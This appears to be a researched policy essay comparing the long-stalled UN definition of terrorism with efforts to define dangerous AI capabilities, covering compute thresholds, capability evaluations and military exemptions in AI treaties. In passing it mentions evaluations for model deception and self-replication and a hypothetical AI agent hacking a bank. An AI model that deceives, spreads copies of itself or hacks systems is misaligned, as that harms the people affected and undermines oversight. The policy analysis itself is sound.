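# Why international agreement on defining dangerous AI capabilities may stall

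## The search for a definition of terrorism and the new talks on AI

International law has no agreed general definition of terrorism. States first tried to write one into a treaty in the 1930s, after a political murder in France, and in October 2026 the United Nations still had an unfinished draft on its agenda. *Defining Terrorism in International Law* (Saul, 2021) describes a basic consensus among governments that terrorism is criminal violence meant to intimidate a population or to coerce a government or an international organisation. But governments disagree about how far the term covers violence by states and by movements fighting for self-determination, and about how it fits with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

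Governments now face a similar task with artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked them to build a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, and researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict or ban the most dangerous systems. Any such agreement must define which systems, or which uses of them, it covers. Whether efforts to agree on a definition will stall as the terrorism talks did depends a good deal on what the definition is for and what kind of thing it describes.

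### What a treaty definition does

The definition in a treaty determines who owes which duties. If a man bombs a railway station in one country and escapes to another, two rules can block his extradition. Many extradition laws require dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both states. Many also contain a political offence exception, which lets a state refuse to surrender someone whose crime was political. A treaty that both states have joined removes the first obstacle if it defines the crime and obliges them to punish it. A further clause declaring the crime non-political removes the second. Police powers, asset freezes and help with evidence can depend on the same wording. The definition matters much less in the law on when states may use force, because those rules depend on concepts such as "armed attack" and, as Saul points out, not on whether the attacker is a terrorist.

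According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, statutory definitions set the reach of a law and of the agency that enforces it, and they give people rights or obligations. A definition that is too narrow leaves out harmful conduct, while one that is too loose leaves people unable to tell in advance whether they are breaking the law, a long-standing complaint about national terrorism statutes.

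The word "terrorism" also conveys blame beyond the blame for murder. It entered politics as a name for state violence, the Jacobin terror of the French Revolution. Since then, on Saul's account, its use has shifted between state and non-state violence depending on who disapproved. Delegates negotiating a definition are therefore bargaining over both the acts it covers and the blame it assigns. A government may be willing to extradite hijackers but still refuse a text that labels a liberation movement it supports as terrorist.

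### From Marseille to Rome, 1934 to 1998

Nineteenth-century states relied on narrower measures. In 1856 Belgium made assassins of heads of state extraditable whatever their motive, and other countries copied the clause. In 1898, 22 states met in Rome to discuss anarchist violence, which they could treat as an attack on every political system. States were more divided over nationalist and separatist violence, and could not agree to remove it from the political offence exception.

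On 9 October 1934 a gunman in Marseille killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou. (Saul calls the killer a Macedonian separatist; *The 1937 Geneva Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism*, a legal study, calls him a Croatian exile.) Italian courts then refused to extradite fugitives in the case because they considered the offence political. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, feared the affair could lead to war and spent three years drafting a treaty in response.

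The League of Nations' *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism* (1937) covered an act only if it was listed in Article 2, was directed at another member state, and was an "act of terrorism" under Article 1. Article 2 listed physical acts: killing or gravely injuring heads of state and public officials, destroying another state's public property, endangering the lives of the public, and supplying arms for any of these. Article 1 required a criminal act against a state "intended or calculated to create a state of terror" in particular persons, a group or the general public. The list is concrete enough, but the definition is circular because murdering a minister is terrorism only if the killer aims to cause terror, which the treaty never defined. Some objected at the time that the phrase "state of terror" was ambiguous and open to abuse. Drafters also rejected proposals to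 define terrorism as a means to a political end.

The extradition article was arguably the worse defect. Article 8 made every duty to extradite subject to the limits already recognised in the requested country's law or practice, so the political offence exception survived. Article 10 required states to prosecute some foreigners they could not extradite, but only if the reason for refusing was unconnected to the offence, which seems to rule out cases refused because the offence was political. On this reading, Italy could have ratified the convention, received the same request as in 1934, and lawfully done nothing. Governments had a respectable reason for keeping the exception, because they were protecting their right to grant asylum while authoritarian regimes were multiplying. The treaty never entered into force because it received only one of the three ratifications it needed.

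Terrorism returned to the UN's agenda in September 1972, days after Palestinian militants attacked Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. The Secretary-General asked the General Assembly to discuss measures to prevent terrorism. Within about two weeks the Assembly had accepted the item but rewritten its title, adding a study of the "underlying causes" of such violence, "which lie in misery, frustration, grievance and despair". The new title already reflected the disagreement over whether to focus on preventing terrorism or on its causes. The Assembly set up a committee of 35 members, which met in 1973, suspended its work, and resumed after a new resolution in December 1976. By 1979 its members had not agreed on a definition, the causes or any measures.

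Governments disagreed even about whether to define terrorism. Rohan Perera's note for the UN's legal library, *Declaration on Measures to Eliminate International Terrorism*, describes two camps. One wanted a precise definition first, one that clearly separated terrorism from struggles for national liberation. The other thought governments were too far apart for a prior definition to be realistic or desirable, and wanted to get on with practical cooperation. From 1987 the General Assembly's resolutions mentioned a possible conference to distinguish terrorism from struggles for national liberation, and a decade later Syria's delegate was still asking the UN legal committee for a definition that would set terrorism apart from "the legitimate struggle against foreign occupation".

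The tone of the debate improved after the Cold War. In 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on Measures to Eliminate International Terrorism* without a vote. It condemned criminal acts "intended or calculated to provoke a state of terror" for political purposes and called them unjustifiable for any reason. Most of this wording, including its circularity, comes from the League's 1937 definition, though the drafters dropped the requirement that the act target a state and added the political purpose. States could accept the wording partly because the declaration created no crime and no liability. Many governments, particularly in the Non-Aligned Movement and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, continued to insist on a legal definition that treated self-determination separately.

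In 1998, states took a draft statute of the International Criminal Court to a conference in Rome. The draft contained three terrorism offences. The first covered sponsoring or committing violence against another state to create terror. The second covered the crimes in six existing treaties on particular methods and targets of attack, and the third covered indiscriminate violence using firearms, explosives or dangerous substances. By Saul's count, 34 states spoke for including terrorism and 23 against. The conference left out all three offences and passed a resolution regretting that states had found "no generally acceptable definition".

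That resolution probably overstates how much the wording mattered. Many of the 23 opponents accepted that terrorism was a serious crime and wanted to wait for a clearer text, and violence in the cause of national liberation was again contentious. But some delegations feared that terrorism cases would politicise the new court, others thought national courts were better placed to handle them, and for some the main problem was the difficulty of investigating such crimes. Saul thinks the challenge "is ultimately not technical", since a treaty can define anything its parties want it to. Negotiations on a comprehensive convention, the draft UN treaty that would make terrorism in general a crime, support his view. According to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* page, the Assembly was still recommending a working group to finish the draft in 2026.

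### What is on the table for AI

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to back it with credible, independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported more modestly that he called on member states to "begin discussions". He wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not manage these alone. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" (the most advanced ones) and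 on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

There is political interest behind this. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. But none of the items on Guterres's list defines what makes a system dangerous, and most of them presuppose a definition. Governments cannot set a baseline for frontier systems until they decide which systems count as frontier, or run a common test until they decide what to test for. A year is also a short time for this work, given that the League spent three years on a treaty that never entered into force.

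The more detailed drafts come from researchers and campaign groups and use some terms that need explaining. A capability is anything an AI system can do when a competent person tries to make it do so, even if its developers built it for something else. For example, a model sold as a writing assistant may also be able to find security holes in software. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Developers adjust the model to its data by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which they can count. Researchers have observed that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but this pattern is not guaranteed to hold.

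*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. Most set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply, and the suggested figures range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some add higher tiers. One draft would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Another uses no number and would forbid development beyond an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist. In many proposals, whether a developer may continue then depends on the results of evaluations, which might test for capabilities such as offensive hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

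### Acts and objects

Terrorism is an act that an observer cannot identify from the physical event alone. If a shell hits a police station, we have to know what the people who fired it were trying to achieve before we can decide whether it was terrorism. Under most positions that states have defended, we also have to know whether they were soldiers, insurgents in a recognised conflict, or neither. Governments are tempted to take sides on both questions.

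A dangerous capability is a property of the model itself. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it can do so on a server in any country, under any owner, and a tester can look for the ability without asking what the owner wants it for. The property is less fixed than weight or length, because capability means what a competent person can get out of the system. The result therefore depends partly on the tester, and Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the questions can shift a model's score considerably. Still, testing a model does not require judging anyone's cause.

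AI misuse, like terrorism, is an act. A treaty that made it a crime to use AI for mass killing would have to define intent, since a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner may ask the same model the same questions. It would also have to specify whether a state's own cyber unit could commit the crime. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Only the harm due to malicious users resembles terrorism, because harm that AI causes on its own has no perpetrator in the ordinary sense. An interviewer in Bridgetown asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes. Under her answer, the company would be liable even if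 nobody intended the hack, roughly as a manufacturer is for a defective product.

One view is that AI definitions will stall for the same reasons as the terrorism definition. If Saul is right that the obstacle there was political, better measurement of AI capabilities will not remove it, because governments already had workable wording for terrorism and objected to how it would affect them and their friends. A capability limit would also affect identifiable parties. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a small number of companies. Those countries can be expected to ask for exemptions for their armed forces, and others to object. Calling a capability "dangerous" may also come to imply blame once everyone knows whose models have it.

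The opposing view is that a definition based on something measurable avoids most of these problems. A state can accept a limit on a class of models without conceding that anyone who built one did wrong. Delegates who want thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ can also settle on 10²⁴, whereas the delegates of the 1970s had no such compromise available when they disagreed over who was a terrorist and who was a freedom fighter. Numbers are also easy to revise. Several of the AI drafts provide for this, and one would have the parties meet every year to do it.

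Numerical thresholds have a mixed record. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers overtook it, and that the controls grew steadily less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. Unlike a definition of terrorism, the threshold required no argument about motives or just causes, but within a few years it no longer indicated military danger. A treaty on AI could fail in the same way, and its parties would then have to specify what danger they had meant the number to measure.

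## The dispute over exemptions in the terrorism convention

India proposed a comprehensive convention in 1996, and governments began negotiating it in the autumn of 2000. Rohan Perera, the Sri Lankan diplomat who chaired the talks, told delegates in 2016 that most of the text was well advanced by the end of 2001, according to Human Rights Voices' *Unofficial Transcript* (2016) of the meeting. Governments had not settled the exclusion clause, which determines whose acts the treaty leaves to other law. By 2002 they had two rival versions, one from the diplomat coordinating the talks and the other from the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a bloc that now has 57 members and calls itself the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Delegates work on the basis that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so the dispute over this clause has held up the other 26 articles ever since.

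### The offence and the duties attached to it

The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2013) contains the draft. Under article 2, a person commits the offence by "unlawfully and intentionally" causing harm, by any means, in order to intimidate a population or to make a government or international organisation do something or refrain from doing it. The harm can be death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or lesser damage that is likely to cause major economic loss. A court can infer the purpose from the "nature or context" of the conduct. Threatening or attempting the crime, organising it, and knowingly contributing to it are also offences.

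This definition is more usable than the League's because it does not rely on an undefined "state of terror". It is also broad. A gang that bombs a courthouse to get its leader released would be guilty even without a political cause. Rioters who burn down private shops to force a government from office might also be guilty if foreigners are among the rioters or the victims. The legal scholar Daniel O'Donnell considers the protection of private property of any kind a significant departure from earlier treaties.

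The duties are much stricter than those of 1937. Article 16 abolishes the political offence exception for these crimes. Article 13 obliges a state that does not extradite a suspect to send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". If these articles had bound Italy in 1934, it would have had to extradite the fugitives from the Marseille case or send the case to its own prosecutors. Article 17 still lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the real aim is to persecute someone for their politics, religion or ethnic origin.

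These duties probably help explain why the exclusion clause became so hard to agree on. Under the League's treaty, a government that sympathised with a fighter could wait until another state requested his extradition and then call his crime political. The new draft removes that option, so a government that wants to protect certain fighters has to get them excluded from the treaty in advance, in wording that every other delegation can object to.

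### Two versions of the exclusion clause

The two texts of 2002 have the same first and last paragraphs. The first paragraph preserves the existing rights of "States, peoples and individuals" under international law, and the coordinator included "peoples" to acknowledge self-determination. The last paragraph provides that the clause does not make unlawful acts lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws. The disagreement is over the two paragraphs in between.

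| | Coordinator's text | OIC text |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime acts outside the convention, where international humanitarian law governs them | Acts of "armed forces during an armed conflict" | Acts of "the parties during an armed conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation" |
| Acts of a state's military forces on official duty that are outside the convention | Excluded "inasmuch as they are governed by other rules of international law" | Excluded "inasmuch as they are in conformity with international law" |

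The coordinator's version excludes soldiers' official acts that are "governed by" another body of international law, while the OIC's excludes them only if they are "in conformity with" that law. An act can be governed by a law and still break it, as when a driver runs a red light. The coordinator's version therefore excludes soldiers' acts even when they violate the other body of law, and the OIC's version does not.

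Most of the coordinator's wording came from the 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings. Saul's *From conflict to complementarity* (2021) lists six sectoral treaties (each covering a single method or target) that now have an exclusion clause for armed conflict. Supporters of the coordinator's text could therefore say that governments had already accepted most of it.

### Three attacks under each version

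Suppose an armed group attacks a barracks in occupied territory and kills several soldiers to make the occupying power withdraw. Under the coordinator's text, whether this is terrorism depends on whether the group counts as "armed forces". Saul reads that term as covering organised non-state groups that are party to an armed conflict, although he cites two scholars who disagree. Occupation by a foreign army is itself a form of international armed conflict, so on Saul's reading the attackers are not terrorists under the convention, though the occupying power might still try them for murder under another law. They are not terrorists under the OIC text either, because they are a party to the conflict.

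The result may change if the attacker is a local shopkeeper who throws a grenade at the same barracks on his own initiative. He belongs to no armed force, so under the coordinator's text he is a terrorist. By the same logic, Ukrainian civilians who threw petrol bombs at Russian troops in March 2022 committed terrorist offences under the bombing treaty, which uses the same words. Saul thinks a sensible reading would make an exception for people who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches. The OIC's word "parties" looks like an attempt to protect people such as the shopkeeper. Saul accepts that it could conceivably cover disorganised groups and civilians who join the fighting, but he doubts that the drafting achieves this.

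If Saul is right, much of the OIC's wartime paragraph is legally unnecessary. The coordinator's text already excludes an organised liberation army from the convention, and the shopkeeper may be covered under both texts. According to the United Nations summary of talks in October 2005, some delegates similarly called the reference to foreign occupation "superfluous" because the law of armed conflict already covers it. Others feared the reference would imply that nothing done in occupied territory could be an offence under the convention. Governments that support the Palestinians also have a political reason to want the reference, even if it is legally unnecessary. It would acknowledge in the treaty itself, rather than leave to legal interpretation, that people who resist occupation are not simply terrorists.

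Suppose an army shells a crowded market during a war to terrify the population. Neither version would treat the soldiers as terrorists. Both exclude acts governed by international humanitarian law, which covers the shelling because it prohibits attacks on civilians. The exclusion applies even though the soldiers broke that law, so prosecutors would have to charge a war crime instead. The same is true of an organised rebel force that shells a market. Both versions, not only the OIC text, therefore exempt some people who kill civilians.

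In the third case, security forces fire on protesters in peacetime to frighten others off the streets. Because there is no armed conflict, only the paragraph on military forces matters. Human rights law governs the shooting, so the coordinator's text excludes soldiers who carry it out on official duty, however unlawful the killings. The OIC text does not exclude them, because they violated international law, so they could be convicted as terrorists. Article 1 defines military forces as armed forces whose primary purpose is national defence or security, together with people who support them under their formal command. A police unit outside that command could therefore be committing terrorism under both texts. Neither text would clearly have protected the French secret agents who blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, since they seem not to have belonged to the armed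 forces.

Article 5 makes this third case rarer than one might expect from the dispute. Most of the convention does not apply if the killing happens in one state, the offenders and victims are all its nationals, the offenders are still there, and no other state has grounds for jurisdiction. The convention would therefore usually not cover a government that shoots its own citizens at home, whichever exclusion clause it contained. The wording of the clause would matter if a foreign student were among the dead, or if the officer who gave the order later fled abroad.

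The biggest legal difference between the two texts is in the peacetime paragraph, which concerns soldiers of established states, although the public argument has mostly been about liberation movements. Governments that want a military exemption in an AI treaty would face the same choice between excluding everything that other law governs and excluding only what that law allows.

### The reasons on each side

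Many Western governments reject the OIC text. In the 2005 talks, critics whom the UN summary does not name argued that a criminal treaty needs precise terms. They said that international humanitarian law defines "armed forces" well, while "parties" is ambiguous and might give suicide bombers a legal defence. They contrasted the OIC text with the Secretary-General's call for a definition covering any act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. In 2013, opponents of including state terrorism said that the convention was a law enforcement treaty about individual guilt, and that the law on state responsibility already dealt with governments' conduct.

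The OIC's supporters answered that "parties" is a familiar term from the Geneva Conventions and that delegates could define it in the treaty if necessary. They denied that their text exempted attacks on civilians, including suicide bombings, and offered to say so explicitly. They said anyone who targeted civilians would face prosecution under either the convention or international humanitarian law. They also thought it unfair to treat a state's army better than its opponents in the same war. Some delegations asked in 2013 what use a "comprehensive" convention would be if it did not cover all terrorist acts, and why certain governments were unwilling to include their own military forces in peacetime. O'Donnell, who is not involved in the dispute, called the matching peacetime exemption in the bombing treaty "an affront to the rule of law".

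India rejects the distinction behind much of this dispute. Biplab Kumar Deb, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN in October 2026 that nobody could separate "good" terrorism from "bad" and that nothing could justify targeting civilians (The New Indian Express, *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack*, 2026). He was speaking about an attack that had killed 26 people the year before. India accuses Pakistan of sponsoring cross-border terrorism, and the draft convention would require every party to ban training camps and to prosecute or extradite suspects. When Pakistan joined the bombing treaty, it declared that nothing in the treaty applied to armed struggle for self-determination against foreign occupation or domination. More than twenty states, including India, objected.

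The OIC's case is arguably strongest on the peacetime paragraph, where its text would make soldiers answerable for conduct that the rival text leaves to other law. Its critics are more persuasive on the word "parties", because even a sympathetic reader cannot be sure whom it would protect. But neither side can accept only the part of the other's text it finds reasonable, because each has treated the clause as a single bargain.

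### The compromises of 2005 and 2007

In July 2005 the coordinator proposed addressing self-determination in the preamble, the introductory part of a treaty, without changing the exclusion clause. The new paragraph would have reaffirmed that the convention did not prejudice peoples' right to self-determination or, where others had forcibly deprived them of it, their right to struggle for it in accordance with international law. Jordan instead proposed an amendment that would have excluded activities in armed conflict from the convention, except for the killing or serious wounding of a protected civilian. Under that text, both the soldiers who shelled the market to terrify people and rebels who did the same could have counted as terrorists.

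Neither idea broke the deadlock. When Perera brought a revised preamble to the working group that October, some delegations were happy to mention self-determination as long as the coordinator's exclusion clause stayed unchanged. Some OIC supporters welcomed the gesture but said it added nothing, because they objected to the clause itself. Others wanted to move the paragraph into the binding part of the treaty. Some delegates thought the words about a right to struggle might condone terrorism, and others replied that a right means little if nobody may exercise it. One suggestion was to delete both contested paragraphs, which would have left judges to work out how the convention fitted with the laws of war.

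Cuba wanted the definition of the offence in article 2 to cover people who control a state's troops and order or permit terrorist acts in violation of international law, so that such commanders would have no "blank cheque". Its opponents replied that this moved towards making states themselves criminals and reopened an article they had thought settled. Cuba said it meant individual commanders. The exchange shows that agreement on article 2 depended partly on what governments expected the exclusion clause to remove from the article's scope.

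In 2007 Maria Telalian of Greece, by then the coordinator, proposed the package that negotiators have worked from since. It kept the two contested paragraphs word for word and added assurances. A new fifth paragraph stated that the convention did not affect the rules of armed conflict, particularly those on acts lawful under international humanitarian law. An addition to the fourth paragraph stated that acts meeting the definition of the offence would "remain punishable" under other laws. A sentence added to the preamble repeated that excluding an act from the treaty did not make it lawful.

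The package changes very little in the three cases. It reinforces the position of an organised group that lawfully attacks a barracks in wartime. The shelling of the market still falls under the law of war crimes. Soldiers who shoot protesters are still outside the convention. The package adds a reminder that someone else may prosecute them, but in practice this may be the government that gave the order. A delegation that wanted the convention itself to cover those soldiers had no legal reason to accept the package.

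Telalian later added a draft resolution to accompany the treaty. It reaffirmed every state's duty not to organise or assist terrorist acts in other countries, and it dropped "comprehensive" from the convention's title. Perera said in 2016 that the difficulty arose partly because people expected the treaty to be definitive, so the negotiators' steering group had proposed a more modest name. The European Union's delegate asked what this would add to the substance.

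By 2013 some delegations were willing to accept the 2007 text without changes if that ended the negotiations, while others objected to treating it as a "take it or leave it" offer. Delegates were also arguing over the word "inasmuch", which some read as "because" and others as "to the extent that". These readings could produce different results when other law regulates only part of a soldier's conduct.

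The consensus rule made agreement harder, because delegations generally wanted a text that nobody opposed. A few pointed out in 2013 that the General Assembly had just adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after consensus failed. The draft convention needs only 22 ratifications to enter into force, so its supporters could have tried to adopt it by vote too. Presumably they have held back because a treaty that the objecting states hadn't joined would do little to help extradite suspects from those states, which is much of what a government like India's wants from it.

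### A political obstacle or a legal one

In 2015 several delegations told the working group that the remaining issues were political rather than legal. Perera agreed in his report to the United Nations, and complained that the delegations most important to a deal had merely repeated their preferred positions. The group could not agree on a recommendation about what to do next. A year later he told delegates that they were on the right track legally and that "what is needed now is the political will."

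That diagnosis suits supporters of the 2007 package, since it implies that the drafting is finished and the other side only has to accept it. Some delegations argued the reverse in 2013, saying that the open questions were substantive legal ones that no accompanying resolution could settle. The third case above suggests they were partly right, because the two texts differ on soldiers who kill unlawfully in peacetime. Still, lawyers could easily write a clause to produce either result, but they cannot persuade a government to expose its own soldiers to foreign terrorism charges. In that sense Perera seems right.

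Governments also judge the wording by how it would affect particular groups. The United Nations' *With World Crises Much Different than Past Sessions, Legal Committee Deliberates Measures* describes the October 2024 debate. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the OIC, asked countries to put Jewish settlement movements on global terrorist lists. Israel's representative saw "no substantive difference" between Hamas and Hizbullah on one side and Islamic State and Al-Qaida on the other. The Palestinian observer said that Israel treated anything a Palestinian did, "short of dying", as terrorism. Jordan and Yemen again asked for a distinction between terrorism and struggle against occupation. Delegates with such different positions can accept the same abstract definition of the offence and still expect it to cover different people.

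### Regional conventions that exempt liberation struggles

Many of the governments that want an exemption already have one in their own treaties. The OIC's 1999 convention on terrorism excludes peoples' armed struggle against "foreign occupation, aggression, colonialism, and hegemony" when it aims at liberation and self-determination in accordance with international law. The Organization of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, adopted a convention with a similar exemption the same year. By January 2024, 43 states had joined that convention.

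These exemptions go further than the text the OIC proposed at the UN, because they depend on the cause of the struggle and do not require the fighters to be parties to an armed conflict. This gives some support to the OIC's claim that its 2002 text was already a compromise. It also makes further concessions harder, because a government that belongs to one of the regional treaties and accepts the coordinator's clause could have to prosecute as a terrorist someone whom its regional treaty does not regard as one.

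The EU's representative reported in 2024 that negotiators in the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, had provisionally agreed on a common definition of terrorism at the technical level, and urged the UN working group to draw inspiration from their discussions. Governments within a region can evidently agree, but regional definitions that exclude different people would not by themselves help with an extradition request from one region to another.

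### The votes and debates of 2026

The General Assembly reviews its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, a non-binding programme from 2006, about every two years. It had always adopted the review by consensus until 1 July 2026, when the United States called for a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, 140 states voted in favour and three voted against (Argentina, Israel and the United States). Only Japan abstained, and its delegate said afterwards that this was a technical error and that Japan had meant to vote yes.

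In that account, none of the three opponents cited the definition of terrorism as a reason for opposing the text. The United States and Israel both called it outdated and too long, and the United States also objected to references to gender, diversity programmes and the UN's development goals. Argentina said it wanted to draw attention to the importance of reviewing the strategy. The OIC regretted that the text left out its proposal to condemn racist and far-right incitement against Muslims. Outside the UN, *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* (Kimari, Alexion and Homstad, 2026) criticised the review for again leaving human rights protections weak.

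The resolution asked states to make every effort to conclude the comprehensive convention. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, told the Assembly that the lack of an agreed legal framework "continues to hobble collective action", according to Herald Globe's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*. The vote is a weak precedent for adopting the convention without consensus, because the strategy does not oblige states to extradite or prosecute anyone, and a state that loses a vote on it gives up very little.

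In 2025 the General Assembly's legal committee, known as the Sixth Committee, had a working group on the convention, which met on 17 October and 6 November. The group's chair reported on 14 November, and a week later the committee adopted a resolution without a vote. According to the United Nations summary, the main result was a recommendation to set up a working group again the next year. The committee returned to the subject in 2026, holding six meetings on 5–7 October. By 6 November 2026 the United Nations page for the new session showed no outcome from that year's group. The committee's calendar, the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* (2026), listed no plenary meetings for 16–19 November.

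In October 2026, India told the UN that a different planned treaty, on punishing crimes against humanity, should cover terrorism (IANS, *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity*, 2026). This might get India some of the cooperation it wants before the exclusion clause is settled, but delegates would still have to decide whose violence counted as terrorism.

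## Military exemptions and state use in AI agreements

Exemptions for national security and defence have held up the terrorism convention since 2002, but governments have agreed on them quickly for AI. A Council of Europe treaty, the European Union's AI Act and the main UN resolutions on AI all exclude some or all military and security uses. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts extra duties on the most powerful models, but none of these texts caps how capable a model may be. An exemption that does little harm to a human rights treaty could defeat the purpose of a treaty that set such a cap.

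### The exemptions in existing texts

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty obliges governments to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, however, a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. A later paragraph excludes matters "relating to national defence" from the treaty's scope.

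The national security paragraph could work like either of the rival clauses in the terrorism talks. If respect for international law is a condition of the exemption, a security service that uses AI for unlawful surveillance loses the exemption, as soldiers who broke the law would under the OIC text, but if the words only record an expectation, the service keeps it. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty states that national security activities must comply with international law, and that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. It does not state whether a breach ends the exemption, and it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The defence paragraph has no qualifying words. Its drafters copied it from the Statute of the Council of Europe, which puts national defence outside the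 organisation's remit.

The explanatory report adds that the national security exemption applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. A private contractor can therefore benefit if its work serves national security, whereas the terrorism draft protects soldiers because of their status. If a system also has other uses, the treaty still covers those. For example, if a police force and an intelligence agency run the same face recognition software, the treaty covers the search for a burglar but not the search for a foreign spy.

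The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the same approach. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems when they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", again regardless of who sells or uses them. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, traces the clause to the last stage of the negotiations and argues that it conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court ruled that the national security exception covered only purely governmental activity, and that EU rules applied once a government imposed duties on private firms. Member states responded by seeking an exemption that also covered private firms, first in a proposed privacy regulation in 2021 and then in the AI Act. They have no common definition of national security, and Vogiatzoglou reports fears that some will stretch it to matters such as border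 control.

The Act's *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law already governs defence policy. Supporters of the coordinator's text in the terrorism talks gave much the same reason for leaving soldiers' conduct to other law. The reason is weaker for AI, because the laws of war contain detailed rules on attacking civilians but none on how to test a model before an army trains its staff on it.

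The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, covered only systems "in the non-military domain", according to the copy held by the Emerging Technology Observatory. That December, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution from its disarmament committee, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which affirmed that international law applies to military AI. In August 2025, the Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The resolution establishing them, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), again limited their activities to "the non-military domain".

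Negotiators widened the military exemption over successive United Nations drafts. The second draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement. In the third, the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The fourth, of 17 July, extended the exemption to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The panel can therefore warn about malicious users, as it has, but it has no mandate to assess how armies use the same models.

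### Why exemptions helped here and not in the terrorism talks

Nobody outside the negotiations can prove that the exemptions were conceded to secure agreement on the Council of Europe's treaty. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, describes asking for the preparatory papers and learning that governments' positions were not public. But the published drafts show that negotiators also narrowed the treaty in other ways. The drafts of 2022 and early 2023 applied directly to companies and gave people specific rights, such as knowing that they were dealing with a machine. Negotiators had largely removed both features by July 2023. The final text lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. Campaign groups blamed the United States and other non-members for diluting the text, although Stoyanova finds the influence of any one state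 hard to document.

The exemptions were easier to accept than those in the terrorism convention because every party can use them on the same terms and nobody has to decide whether a movement's cause is just. In the terrorism talks, protecting one government's soldiers meant exposing the fighters another government supported, or the reverse. The AI treaty also creates no crime and no duty to extradite, so a government can accept another's exemption without giving up a suspect it wants to try. And the treaty mostly concerns how each state treats people affected by AI under its own authority, so an exemption for Norway's intelligence service, for example, would do little harm to Japan.

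That last reason would not apply to a treaty limiting dangerous capabilities. A government would accept such a limit largely because its rivals did too. If military laboratories were exempt, each side would have to assume that the other kept its most dangerous models there, and would have a reason to do the same. Rival governments share an interest in keeping these models away from criminals, so the treaty could still help against misuse by private groups, but it would not slow an arms race between states.

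Critics think the Council of Europe's AI treaty conceded too much on national security, even for a human rights treaty. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security paragraph as a "blanket exemption". During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) pointed out that the main human rights treaties do not exclude national security. They let governments restrict certain rights to protect it if the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A court can then review whether a particular wiretap was justified. A government can avoid such a review under the AI treaty by not applying the treaty to its national security activities, though its older human rights obligations still bind it.

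As of 23 October 2026, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl). Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Dropping defence and national security may have made the treaty easier to sign, but no country has ratified it yet.

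### The United States and China

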